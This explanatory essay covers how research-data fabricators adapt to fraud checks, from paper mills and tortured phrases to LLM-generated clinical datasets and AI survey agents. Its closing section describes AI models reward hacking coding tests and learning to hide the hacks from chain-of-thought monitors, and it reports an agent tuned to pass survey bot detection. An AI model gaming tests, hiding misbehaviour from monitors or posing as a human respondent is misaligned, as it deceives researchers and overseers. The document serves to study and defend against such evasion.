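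Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had baseline p-values above 0.01, so the test would not have flagged them at that threshold. By then the method had been public for at least five years, and Carlisle's 2017 scan had drawn press attention to it. The authors could have made sure their tables passed.

But the test could easily have missed these trials even if no fabricator had known about it. Suppose a fabricator always keeps two groups closer together than they would be in half of honest trials. With five independent baseline variables, the combined result crosses a 1% threshold only about 18% of the time. If investigators combine ten such trials by the same person, the result crosses it almost every time. This is why the test worked well on Fujii's many trials but is weak against an author who submits only one.

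The older trials support the same conclusion. Most of the retracted trials from 2000 to 2015 also had unremarkable baseline data, and many of them predate the test. At *Anaesthesia*, the share of trials with a p-value below 0.01 hardly changed between the two periods. The spreadsheets also suggest that the authors gave little thought to statistical checks. Someone who pastes the same block of patients into a file several times is saving effort, and if the copied patients are real or realistic, the group averages will look normal anyway.

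The weakness of summary data is enough to explain the 61 trials, although a few careful authors may have prepared for the test, and Carlisle could not have distinguished them from the rest. The routine request for spreadsheets was closer to a held-out check, at least when the journal introduced it, because authors had little reason to expect that anyone would sort their rows or plot their columns. Ioannidis suspects that the request caught only clumsy manipulators and that more skilful ones sent in clean files.

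The new policy did not deter submissions at first. *Anaesthesia* received about two Chinese trials a month before March 2019 and nearly four a month in the following year. Carlisle's data end in March 2020, which is too soon to tell whether authors later sent better spreadsheets.

### What happened to the rejected trials

Authors could send a rejected trial to another journal, and confidentiality rules prevented the editors of *Anaesthesia* from warning anyone. Carlisle later found that 24 of the trials with false data had been published, including 15 zombies. *Anaesthesia* had published three of the 24. Two of these had small errors that the authors corrected, and the third was the trial with 536 patients. Other journals published the remaining 21.

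Bramley and colleagues counted 62 trials that had raised concerns. Authors resubmitted 36 of them, to *Anaesthesia* or another journal, and Bramley's team found evidence that 11 of these had been changed before resubmission. The journal had usually asked the authors to explain the problems, so they knew at least roughly what Carlisle had noticed, and any who then altered invented data were adapting to a check.

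But an honest author who has learned of a mistake should also change the data. Among the resubmitted trials, authors had changed 5 of the 13 with milder problems and 6 of the 23 zombies. If fabricators had made most of the changes, we would expect the rate to be higher among the zombies, although these numbers are small. Authors apparently saw no need to change the other 17 zombies, perhaps because they could find a journal that did not ask for spreadsheets.

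### Paper mills and requests for raw data

A paper mill deals with many journals for years. It therefore has more opportunity to learn what they check, and more reason to use what it learns, than an author who fabricates one trial and may never submit to the same journal again. Many mills specialise in laboratory studies of cancer and other diseases. Their papers often contain Western blots, images in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains.

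In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reports on 180 manuscripts he handled as editor of the journal *Molecular Brain*. He asked for raw data for 41 of them, typically because the results looked "too beautiful to be true". The authors withdrew 21 of the 41, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. For seven manuscripts, the authors sent files that did not match the reported results.

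These seven could be early examples of data invented on demand, but Miyakawa did not establish that, and he grants that a mismatch can be an honest mistake. He also did not show that any authors had bought their papers from a mill. He does document that other journals later published 14 of the 40 manuscripts, 12 of them in journals whose policies require or recommend that authors share data with readers. When he wrote to request the data behind those 12 papers, ten groups of authors never replied, one refused, and one sent data for only one of six samples.

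A German pharmacology journal had a similar experience with papers that its editor attributed to mills. In *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills*, Seifert (2021) describes how science blogs alerted him in February 2020. He stopped all publication and peer review until authors had supplied original data. This blocked 10 accepted papers and removed another 30 from review. Nearly all their authors ignored his requests, despite up to ten reminders. Others blamed the pandemic, and one said a child had spilled coffee into the computer. In June 2020 the journal began requiring original data with submissions, along with complete images of every blot and an institutional email address.

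At that point the mills, or at least their customers, seem to have had no answer to a request for data, but a year later some did. FEBS's *The raw truth about paper mills* introduces a June 2021 article by Jana Christopher, an image analyst for FEBS Press, about the features of mill manuscripts, including what the publisher calls the "'raw data' made available by paper mills". In *Image Integrity screening in biomedical research publication*, Christopher (2023) advised journals to specify exactly what they will accept, such as uncropped microscope images with the correct date, and warned them not to accept replacements for missing originals.

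This is fairly good evidence that a check changed what mills do. A mill that sells an invented blot needs only the cropped picture that appears in the paper, so if the uncropped "original" is fake, the mill almost certainly made it because an editor might ask for one. The timing fits too, although Seifert and Christopher worked for different journals and may have dealt with different mills. Seifert could also have missed a mill that already had such files in 2020, because he identified the fraudulent papers partly by their lack of data.

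### Synonyms that defeat plagiarism software

Journals have long used software that checks manuscripts for strings of words that match published text. A copied passage can pass if somebody replaces enough of its words with synonyms. Programs that do this automatically don't recognise technical terms, so they turn "random forest", a machine-learning method, into "arbitrary timberland". In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave such expressions their name and used them to find suspicious papers, mainly in computer science.

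Their preliminary searches suggested that major databases contained several thousand papers with tortured phrases. Hardly anyone had complained about them, and in June 2021 PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, had no comments on any of the 1,078 papers the three researchers had examined most closely. In July, the publisher Elsevier published warnings about six special issues of a single computing journal.

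*From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) stresses that these phrases do not come from authors who struggle with English. Someone who writes about random forests in a second language will have learned the term from other papers. Replacing it makes the text harder to understand, and the only benefit to the author is protection from a search for matching words. This change is therefore easier to attribute to a check than any other change to the content of papers in this period, even without a confession from anyone who used the software. The synonyms did not protect against a check of the data, which may have been invented, copied or absent.

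The disguise also created new evidence. Cabanac and colleagues built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches the literature for known tortured phrases and leaves the final judgement to a human reader. It detects crudely disguised text that plagiarism software misses, but not plain copying, which plagiarism software catches. Mills that knew only about plagiarism checks had disguised their text in ways the screener could detect, so it worked as a held-out check on papers already in print.

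A language model can get past both plagiarism checkers and the screener for tortured phrases. It can reword a paragraph but keep a technical term such as "random forest", since it has seen the term in many contexts. Paper mills therefore had a reason to replace their old paraphrasing programs as soon as better ones were available, whether or not they had heard of the screener. A decline in tortured phrases would therefore be weak evidence that the screener had changed anyone's behaviour.

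Other mills had not needed odd synonyms. All the papers that Seifert attributed to mills had passed his journal's plagiarism software, and their English was generally decent. After he withdrew one of them, about a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease, it reappeared at another journal with a completely different list of authors. Its title now used "mineralocorticoid receptor", a correct name for the same thing, in place of "aldosterone receptor". He guessed that the mill had resold the paper without telling the new customers about its history.

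### Reused and assembled images

FEBS Press has checked images before publication since 2015. At first it found mostly honest mistakes and a few isolated cases of misconduct. In 2018, according to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, Christopher noticed that manuscripts by apparently unconnected authors contained Western blots with identical backgrounds and suspiciously similar bands. Somebody seemed to have pasted bands from a common stock onto the same empty background.

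Mills seem more likely to have assembled images this way for efficiency than in response to screening. The method produces hundreds of different results from a few real blots. It also leaves no complete copy for a reader to recognise, but mills worried about comparisons between papers would not have used the same background again and again. An editor who sees one manuscript at a time cannot notice the repetition, and mills had benefited from that without changing anything.

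In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues used comments on PubPeer to identify 2,213 articles that shared images with other articles. The articles formed clusters, and those in the same cluster tended to appear at about the same time and with the same publisher, as one would expect if a paper mill used one set of images for each batch of papers. Journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213 articles.

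The decline in these articles after 2020 does not show that mills adapted. About 21% appeared in 2019 and another 21% in 2020, but only 6% in 2021 and 2% from 2022 onwards. More journals began to use software that detects duplicate images during those years, so mills might have stopped reusing them. But readers often take years to notice a duplicate, and Richardson and colleagues collected the comments at the beginning of 2024, so the most recent papers would have had the fewest comments even if mills had changed nothing.

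Mills can also use image generators instead of reusing images. Christopher points out that automated screening tools look only for duplications, and that generated images can be nearly impossible to recognise as fake by eye. A mill that switched to generated images would disappear from a count of duplicates, just as it would if it went out of business. To tell which had happened, investigators would need a test for generated images or access to the original experiments.

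### Papers based on public data

Mills can also avoid inventing data. The biochemistry journal Bioscience Reports told COPE, which advises editors on publication ethics, that its first measures against mills included requiring raw data for Western blots. In 2021 the journal's editors wrote in *A new chapter for a better Bioscience Reports* that they were also receiving mill papers that analysed public data sets, especially in cancer research.

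A paper based on an open health survey can meet a request for raw data, because the data are genuine and anyone can download them. Its conclusions can still be worthless. A survey that records 100 habits or exposures and 50 diseases offers 5,000 possible pairs. If none of them were really connected, about 250 would still pass the usual 5% significance test. A paper mill can write up each of these with the same template, changing only the names of the exposure and the disease. Fraud checks on the data would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in leaving out the pairs that were not significant.

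There is little evidence that mills turned to public data because journals began asking for raw blots. The editors of Bioscience Reports mention public data as one of several trends, but they do not attribute its growth to their new rule. Analysing a free data set is also cheaper than assembling images, so mills would have had a reason to switch even if no journal had asked for blots. A better test would check whether the same mill changed its products after a journal changed its rules, and compare it with mills that sold to journals without such rules.

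### Moving to other journals

Richardson and colleagues followed one organisation, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), over time. ARDA advertises conferences, thesis writing and publication in journals, and its website lists the journals in which it can guarantee a place. The researchers used archived copies of the site to reconstruct the list from 2018 to 2024. It grew from 14 journals to 86, and 188 titles appeared on it at some point. The journals sometimes published articles unrelated to their stated subject, such as one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV care.

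Many universities give credit only for articles in journals covered by a major database such as Scopus. If Scopus drops a journal, papers in it lose most of their value to ARDA's customers. In 2020, ARDA listed 39 journals that Scopus covered. Scopus later dropped 13 of them, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered that year. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of journals that Scopus had dropped in 2020 or 2021, and it later listed new ones. Richardson and colleagues call this "journal hopping".

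Both the measure and the response are dated here, which is rare in the history of scientific fraud. The timing is not exact, because Scopus sometimes backdates its decisions and the researchers knew only the year. But ordinary turnover would not remove so many of the journals Scopus dropped from the list in the same month, so there is little doubt that Scopus's decisions caused the change. As with Fujii's move to gynaecology and surgery journals, though, the change was in where papers were published. The list does not show that anyone began to fabricate data differently, and fabricators had no need to if the new journals checked as little as the old ones.

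A cooperative editor makes it easy to get fabricated papers into even a well-run journal. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could look for editors whose accepted articles were later retracted or criticized on PubPeer more often than chance would explain. They identified 45 suspicious people, including those whose own papers had gone to such editors unusually often. These 45 made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and had handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30% of the retracted ones. Of the 45, 25 had written retracted articles themselves. One group, editors between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another.

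Some of these editors may only have been careless or unlucky in the papers they received. But when an editor cooperates with a mill, the quality of the fake hardly matters, because the person who should check the paper has decided to let it through. This may be why many mill papers remain so crude. The number of suspected mill papers has doubled every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole has doubled every 15 years, although suspected papers have increased partly because investigators are searching harder. Investigators have found many of these papers by their tortured phrases and duplicated images, so the count is poor evidence about mills that had already learned to avoid both.

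## 2023 to 2026: language models produce data that pass forensic tests

A paper mill that reuses images or downloads a public survey avoids the work of inventing new data for every paper. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do much of that work in minutes. In November 2023, a group led by the Italian ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare published a paper about a clinical trial that they had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, invent. *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (Pesquisa FAPESP, 2024) explains that the trial supposedly compared two kinds of corneal transplant in 160 men and 140 women. The invented results favored one operation because the researchers had asked for that. A real trial with 77 patients had found the two about equally good for up to two years after surgery.

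The data were convincing only at first glance. Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu examined them for *Nature* and found names that did not match the patients' sex and too many ages ending in 7 or 8. Matthias Wjst obtained the file from the Italian group and described seven flaws in it in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* on Science Surf. For instance, the file included planned operations at weekends and an implausible number of 17-year-old patients. No patient had any missing values, and Stapel's questionnaires had been almost as complete.

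Wilkinson and Lu thought it suspicious that patients' eye test results before surgery were unrelated to their results afterwards, but Wjst did not expect a strong relation. He said that genuine clinical data would have helped him judge the file.

Giannaccare's group wanted to show how quickly a model could produce a false result, and nobody checked the file and sent it back for improvement. Its flaws are therefore those of a first attempt in 2023. Wjst thought a credible data set would be much harder to make than *Nature*'s news story had suggested.

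### Fakes revised after a forensic examination

Wjst later joined some of the same Italian researchers in a second study, which he announced in Science Surf's *Fighting AI with AI*. It is the clearest documented case of someone revising fakes to pass known checks. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, describe how they asked GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, for 12 data sets in November 2024. The data belonged to three fictional studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. The team ran 304 tests on the 12 files and found 103 signs of fabrication, a rate of 34%. The most notable were these:

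| Flaw in the first 12 data sets | Times found |
|---|---|
| Names that did not match the patient's sex | 12 |
| First visits at weekends | 12 |
| Hardly any correlation between study variables | 12 |
| Wrongly calculated ages | 9 |
| Repetitive patterns in last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious shape of a variable's distribution | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

The team then used these findings to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the model, which produced 12 new data sets. They repeated the examination and found only 14 signs of fabrication in 304 tests (4.6%). Four of the 12 sets passed as authentic. The others still had problems, including variables with suspicious distributions.

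The experiments at Tilburg could not show whether expecting a test changed how people fabricated data. Here the same team faked the same kinds of study before and after seeing the test results, so seeing the results almost certainly caused the improvement. However, the fabricators were researchers studying the problem, and the experiment does not measure how many real fabricators use test results this way.

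It also shows how a language model can help a fabricator more than a random number generator, which supplies only randomness. The model has also been trained on a great deal of text about eye clinics. In the first round it made little use of that knowledge, dating some clinic visits on Sundays and leaving related measurements uncorrelated. Once the researchers pointed out such faults, it could correct most of them.

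Four passes out of 12 may sound like the work of a few exceptionally good fakes, but the average flag rate is enough to explain them. Each data set went through about 25 tests. If each test independently had a 4.6% chance of flagging a refined set, the chance of a set passing them all was

$$\left(1-\frac{14}{304}\right)^{304/12} \approx 0.30$$

which predicts 3.6 clean sets out of 12. At the first round's rate of 34%, only about one set in 36,000 would have been clean.

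The tests were probably not independent, though. One fault can set off several tests, as when a badly invented variable has both an odd distribution and repetitive digits. The 14 flags would then fall on fewer data sets, leaving more of them clean. But all 12 sets came from the same instructions, so a fault that the instructions overlooked could recur across sets, leaving fewer clean. These two effects may roughly cancel out, so the close match between 3.6 and 4 is not evidence that the tests were independent.

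We also don't know how genuine data would have done. If honest data failed each test 5% of the time, a common threshold, just over a quarter of honest sets would pass all 25. The true figure is probably higher, because honest data should almost never fail some of these tests, such as the comparison of names and sex. The study can't provide that figure because all 24 of its data sets were fabricated.

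The study also lacks a held-out check. Taloni and colleagues wrote the instructions after seeing what their tests had found, then used the same tests again. The refined data may be more realistic in general, or only better at passing those tests. Matching names to sex helps with one check and no others, whereas realistic correlations could also help with tests that nobody had run. A second team could have distinguished between these possibilities by running its own tests. Without that, the 14 flags are weak evidence of how the refined data would do on other tests, for the same reason that a fake chosen after many private attempts can fail the next independent check.

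### AI agents that answer surveys

Research on online surveys has since supplied the missing comparison. In this field, the fabricator is often a participant who is paid about a dollar to answer a survey and has an AI agent answer it instead, deceiving the researcher. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that gave coherent answers and passed a broad range of quality checks.

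In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on three commercial AI agents. They kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of the people but more than 40% of the agents failed. None of the five depends on AI being less capable than people. One measures the rhythm of typing, and another uses questions that are too hard for nearly everyone but easy for a language model.

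The team then recruited independent experts to build agents that could complete the survey undetected. Experts who knew nothing about the survey's contents built six of the agents. The designer of a seventh knew every test and could run the agent on the survey and improve it based on what went wrong.

| Agents working without human help | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| Three commercial agents with brief advice on avoiding detection | 100% |
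| The same agents, told about the general kinds of test | 100% |
| Six purpose-built agents, designed without knowledge of the tests | 100% |
| One purpose-built agent, designed with full knowledge and practice | 0% |

General advice about the tests did not help agents that worked alone. When a person assisted them, the rates were between 67% and 100%. The tests lost all their power only against the agent whose designer could practise on the actual tests. This effect was larger than in the eye studies, where a third of the refined sets passed. Zhang and colleagues could also compare it with results from agents developed without access to those tests.

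The last row depends on a single agent and a single designer, who did not try to defeat one of the five tests, the commercial bot detector reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken the terms of use of web browsers. The experiment also combined knowledge with practice, so it cannot show which mattered more. Because the team chose the five tests for their results on the people and the commercial agents, those results somewhat overstate how well the tests work. The contrast between 100% and 0% is the most trustworthy part of the study because the team did not use the purpose-built agents to choose the tests.

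The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when participants earned $1, so nobody would use it to make money. Perez-Richet and Skreta's model of falsification predicts that a test can still work when everyone knows how it operates, as long as cheating costs more than it earns. In a commentary on the study, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) are not reassured by this protection because AI agents are rapidly becoming cheaper. It also works only against participants who want the fee. Someone trying to sway an opinion poll might be willing to pay $6 per response, and a researcher who invents survey data doesn't need an agent to complete the survey.

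Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests and keep developing new ones. Tchernichovski and Jacoby reply that this is difficult in a science that depends on shared, reproducible methods, since the operators of agents can learn from every published set of tests which behaviour to suppress. They suggest also examining respondents' answers as a group. Copies of one agent tend to give more similar answers than different people do, so the responses to a survey may be suspiciously uniform even if each looks normal. Simonsohn caught Smeesters in a similar way, because group averages that were individually unremarkable were too close together.

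Researchers disagree about how many agents already answer surveys. On the seven platforms that Zhang and colleagues examined, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed were probably humans who pasted text or looked up answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The survey company Prolific paid for that study and built its detector. Neither study could count agents that passed its tests. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others have overstated the danger and confused separate risks, though one of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

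Some operators make no effort to hide. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (2026) describes a survey that expected about 60 responses and received 32 in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had produced most of the responses. The jump was large enough to notice without a statistical test, but an operator who had sent only 20 responses might have escaped attention.

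### Images that reviewers cannot judge

Images altered by AI have passed visual inspection by experts, which was already a weak check. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 52 images of Western blots and animal tumours from 16 published studies. They used ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator, to make a copy of each in which the result appeared reversed. They then showed all 104 images to 24 researchers with doctorates and over five years' experience. These reviewers rejected 38.5% of the fakes and the same share of the genuine images, so their verdicts did not help distinguish the two.

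Three commercial detectors, designed mainly for everyday pictures, had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.73 and 0.49. The best would rate a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine image about four times in five, which is too unreliable to support an accusation. Luo and colleagues typically needed 5 to 10 attempts per image and discarded the failures. The results therefore overstate how often the generator succeeds at a first attempt, but they are a fairer guide to what an editor might receive, because a fabricator would discard the failures too.

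Nothing here suggests that the team adapted to a detector. They kept the images that looked right to them, and those images also looked right to other people. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites a similar result for microscope images, in which 250 scientists distinguished real from AI-made examples with 40% to 51% accuracy.

### A detector trained on one model's fakes

Automated detectors can do much better than people when the kind of fake is known in advance. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write articles about natural language processing, with tables of results from experiments that nobody had run. They compared 976 of these articles with 1,012 recent ones by human authors.

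Their detector uses an older language model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable a table is. For a sequence of $n$ symbols $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the model gives each symbol a probability based on the symbols before it, and the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among ten equally likely symbols. The detector calculates perplexity separately for a table's headings and labels and for its digits. In the invented tables, the labels looked conventional, but the digits were more surprising than expected for such labels. The invented numbers also had more repeated values and smoother trends than real experiments produce. Stapel and Fujii had also made their data too regular.

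The detector reached an AUROC of 0.987 on new articles by GPT-4o, while three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye reached 0.66. When Huang and colleagues tried the detector on articles by GPT-5.2, a later model, the AUROC fell to 0.883. An editor would have to set a threshold that rarely accuses honest authors. At a threshold meant to flag about 5% of human articles, the detector caught 93% of GPT-4o's fakes but only 43 of the 197 by GPT-5.2, or 22%. In the GPT-5.2 test, it also flagged 11 of 203 human articles.

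The detector's catch rate fell from 93% to 22% on GPT-5.2's tables because the newer model makes different mistakes from the one whose fakes the detector had learned to recognise. Nobody had revised the tables to beat the detector. An editor who saw only the drop might well conclude that fabricators had studied the test, when they had just used the current version of a popular product. A detector of this kind needs new examples whenever a new model comes out.

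### Why a full record is harder to invent

Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) argue in *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* that if a few figures or tables are easy to invent, physics journals could ask for much more. They used ChatGPT to synthesize measurements of quantum electronic devices, including the noise of a common laboratory amplifier. Simple equations describe the clearest effects in this field, so ChatGPT could do this without a large collection of real data to learn from. In one example, changing a narrow strip of a genuine measurement made an ordinary result suggest a major discovery.

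A typical article in the field shows 5 to 10 data sets out of hundreds or thousands, so a fabricator has to invent only those. The complete record of an experiment may contain thousands of files, with instrument settings, temperatures and times. Each device also has its own peculiarities, which should reappear whenever somebody measures it. ChatGPT could not keep a long series of files consistent and lost track of its own changes. Frolov and Kravchenko therefore recommend publishing as much of the original data as possible.

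They did not ask other experts to tell their fakes from real measurements, so the claim that the fakes are realistic rests partly on their own judgement. Their defence may also be temporary, because they found that the model had improved considerably between 2023 and 2026 and they expect further progress. The size of the files is a weak barrier, because a program can write far more data than a language model can read at once. Consistency is a better barrier, but only if somebody checks it.

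*Scientific slop* (2026), an article about AI and genomics, points out that plausible data are easy to generate, while verifying them is slow and may require the original samples or instruments. It concludes that science cannot rely mainly on detecting fraud afterwards.

### Recording where data come from

In his 2024 lecture, *Can we trust the data?*, Carlisle had similarly said that fabricators know they are in an arms race and improve their methods as editors find new ways to catch them. He predicted that AI would help them produce spreadsheets that evade even the best defences. He named no fabricator who had improved in this way, and most of the false spreadsheets he had caught at *Anaesthesia* were crude. His prediction about AI looks better supported than his claim that fabricators improve their methods, since Taloni and colleagues published their refined data sets a year later.

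He thought the institutions where research takes place would have to solve the problem by establishing provenance, a record of where each data point came from and who has handled it. One of his suggestions was a blockchain ledger that tracks every measurement from acquisition, for example at the end of an endoscope, to analysis. Independent people and machines could read the data but not change them.

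Such a ledger makes later changes visible by chaining the entries together. For each new entry $x_i$, a computer calculates a short code

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, x_i)$$

from the entry and the code before it. The function $H$ is designed so that even a tiny change in the data gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find other data that give the same one. If someone alters the fortieth patient's blood pressure, the fortieth code no longer fits, and neither does any code after it. An outsider has to keep a copy of the latest code, however, because a researcher who controls the whole ledger could edit the data and calculate all the codes again.

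The ledger can prove that nobody has changed an entry since it was made, but not that the entry was true. Frolov and Kravchenko point out that software could alter a measurement just before it reaches the record, and the ledger would then preserve the false value.

In *Addressing researcher fraud*, Kennedy (2024) relies on more ordinary methods, which he knows from working for about 15 years on clinical trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A secure archive receives a copy of the raw data, ideally before the researchers have access to them. An audit trail lists every later change with its author, date and reason. Only named people can alter the data. The team corrects errors and locks the database before anyone learns which patients received which treatment. Monitors visit the clinics and compare the trial's database with the clinics' medical records.

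That last comparison would have exposed the GPT-4 trial immediately, however realistic its digits were, because no clinic had treated the patients. Outside records also provided the strongest evidence in earlier cases. Fujii's institutions could not find his original data, and LaCour's survey firm had never heard of his project.

Kennedy recalls an FDA auditor asking how he knew that the programmer importing laboratory data had not changed it. Kennedy could answer that a second person had compared a random part of the programmer's output with a copy the programmer could not alter. In his experience, academics usually answer that the programmer is competent and honest. He writes that he would have failed the audit if he had given that answer.

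Random selection is valuable because a fabricator can know all about the check and still be unable to practise against it. Suppose a trial reports 200 patients, 20 of whom don't exist, and an auditor looks up the medical records of 20 patients chosen at random. The chance of missing every invented patient is

$$\binom{180}{20}\Big/\binom{200}{20} \approx 0.11$$

The fabricator can't reduce the risk of being caught by privately testing different versions of the spreadsheet, because the auditor's choice of patients doesn't depend on the numbers in it. Inventing fewer patients does reduce the risk, but it also limits how far the fabrication can change the result. With only 2 invented patients, the auditor would miss both 81% of the time. The alternative is to forge medical records for all the invented patients, which is much more work than editing a column of figures.

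Kennedy considers some of these measures, notably archiving the raw data and keeping a log of changes, so cheap that no researcher has a good excuse to omit them. Automatic audit trails take money and effort to set up but little to run. Trained auditors and quality-control staff are expensive. He accepts that most academic research may not need them and would reserve them for important or controversial work. He argues from experience and gives no figures on how much fraud the measures prevent, so it remains uncertain how much protection a given amount of spending would provide.

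### False data at the source

Kennedy writes that with a secure archive and a full audit trail, the only fraud still hard to detect is fraud during data collection. He saw an example in his first research job, where the laboratory director was tampering with the electronic equipment during experiments. The staff secretly made a second recording from a point in the circuit upstream of the tampering. The two recordings differed, a hidden colleague saw the director tampering, and the director lost his job. An audit trail that began downstream of the tampering would have recorded the false data as original.

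AI agents that answer surveys create the same problem, even when the researcher is honest. The platform can accurately log when each answer arrived and prove that nobody edited it afterwards, but the answer still isn't a person's opinion.

Kennedy recommends having two people present at the most important steps, or recording them. Where that is too burdensome, he suggests telling staff that they will be observed occasionally, but not when. He designed these safeguards mainly to stop one person acting alone and expects them to work less well against people working together. A clinic could invent patients and write matching medical records, and a paper mill already employs many people to deceive editors. He therefore wants professional auditors who are independent of the researchers, as financial auditors are of the companies they inspect. He expects journals that depend on technical detection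 to face a "never-ending technology race" in which they always lag behind.

For surveys, checking the source means checking the participants. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect platforms to turn to video, eye tracking and biometric identification, which would be expensive to fake with an AI agent. But they warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry would be the most likely to refuse. Online surveys had been especially useful for reaching these people, so screening out AI agents this way could make the results less representative of the population.

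## 2025 and 2026: AI systems trained against monitors

Training can fit an AI system's behaviour to a test without anyone intending it, with a result similar to a fabricator deliberately revising a data set until it passes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a model can also raise it by reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. For instance, it can write a program that only returns the answers its tests expect.

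Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the answer or action. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. A developer with a good monitor may try to discourage misbehaviour by deducting points during training for every attempt it flags. This favours anything that avoids the deduction, which can include obfuscation, where the model still misbehaves but in ways that are harder for the monitor to see.

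### Penalising what a monitor sees

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained reasoning models on realistic coding tasks, with rewards that depended on passing a program's tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the paper at length in *The Most Forbidden Technique* and lists some of the models' hacks. In one case the model found the solution in files accidentally left behind, and in others it returned what the tests expected. Two hacks that stopped the tests from running properly became so common that the team had to block them by hand.

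The reasoning usually revealed the hacks, because nothing in training had discouraged the model from writing about them. A monitor that read the reasoning was far more accurate than one that saw only the actions. Someone who sees only the code has to guess whether a strange shortcut was a mistake, but the reasoning often includes the plan.

Then the team made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. At first this made the model more capable than one trained without the monitor, and it hacked no more often than that model did. Later in training, the model kept hacking while its reasoning looked harmless. In a simpler task with an easily recognised hack, the penalised model hacked less than an unpenalised one, but still fairly often, and the monitor did not flag the remaining hacks. The team could count them only because this task had a separate, reliable way to recognise a hack, which most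 real tasks lack.

A simple calculation shows how one penalty can produce both results. Suppose that a hack always passes the tests and earns 1 point, while an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and is never flagged. If the monitor flags a hack with probability $q$ and each flag costs $\alpha$ points, a hack earns on average

$$1-\alpha q$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, a hack earns 0.1 points on average, so training favours honest attempts, which earn more. But reasoning varies between attempts, and the monitor may flag some hacks only 20% of the time. Those hacks earn 0.8 points on average, twice as much as honest work. If they are rare at the start, early training mainly replaces visible hacks with honest solutions, and longer training then makes the rare hacks common. Raising the penalty to 5 points would reduce their average reward to zero, but would not affect hacks that the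 monitor never flags.

### Obfuscation beyond the training tasks

Training can change a model's reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend on that reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (CoT is short for chain of thought) describes models that were penalized for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated. Their reasoning also stopped mentioning the cheating, even when it was relevant to the task. The same model writes both, so a habit it learns in one can easily spread to the other.

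In May 2026, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that obfuscation can also carry over to tasks outside the training. They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and four kinds of multiple-choice question that included leaked information, such as a grader's incorrect scores or the user's own opinion. They told the model to ignore this information, but the reward favoured using it. A monitor penalised any mention of this hack, in some runs in the reasoning and in others only in the summary that a user would see. The team trained on three kinds of question and tested on the fourth, as well as on medical questions in which a user held a dangerous false belief.

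Either penalty could produce models that hacked on the unseen questions while a monitor reading their reasoning flagged very little. In one medical case, the model chose the user's mistaken treatment for a burn, and its reasoning did not reveal why. The published curves are the clearest examples from four runs, so they overstate the typical effect. Removing the formatting that had marked the leaked information made the obfuscation weaker, and it did not appear in every task. The models also did not need to reason to hack, which probably made the hacking easier to leave out of their reasoning. The experiment shows that obfuscation can spread this way, but not how often it does in commercial training.

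### Detectors that read a model's internals

A monitor can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations $h$ by fixed weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers choose a probe's weights so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones low. Some have proposed making models honest by training them against such probes.

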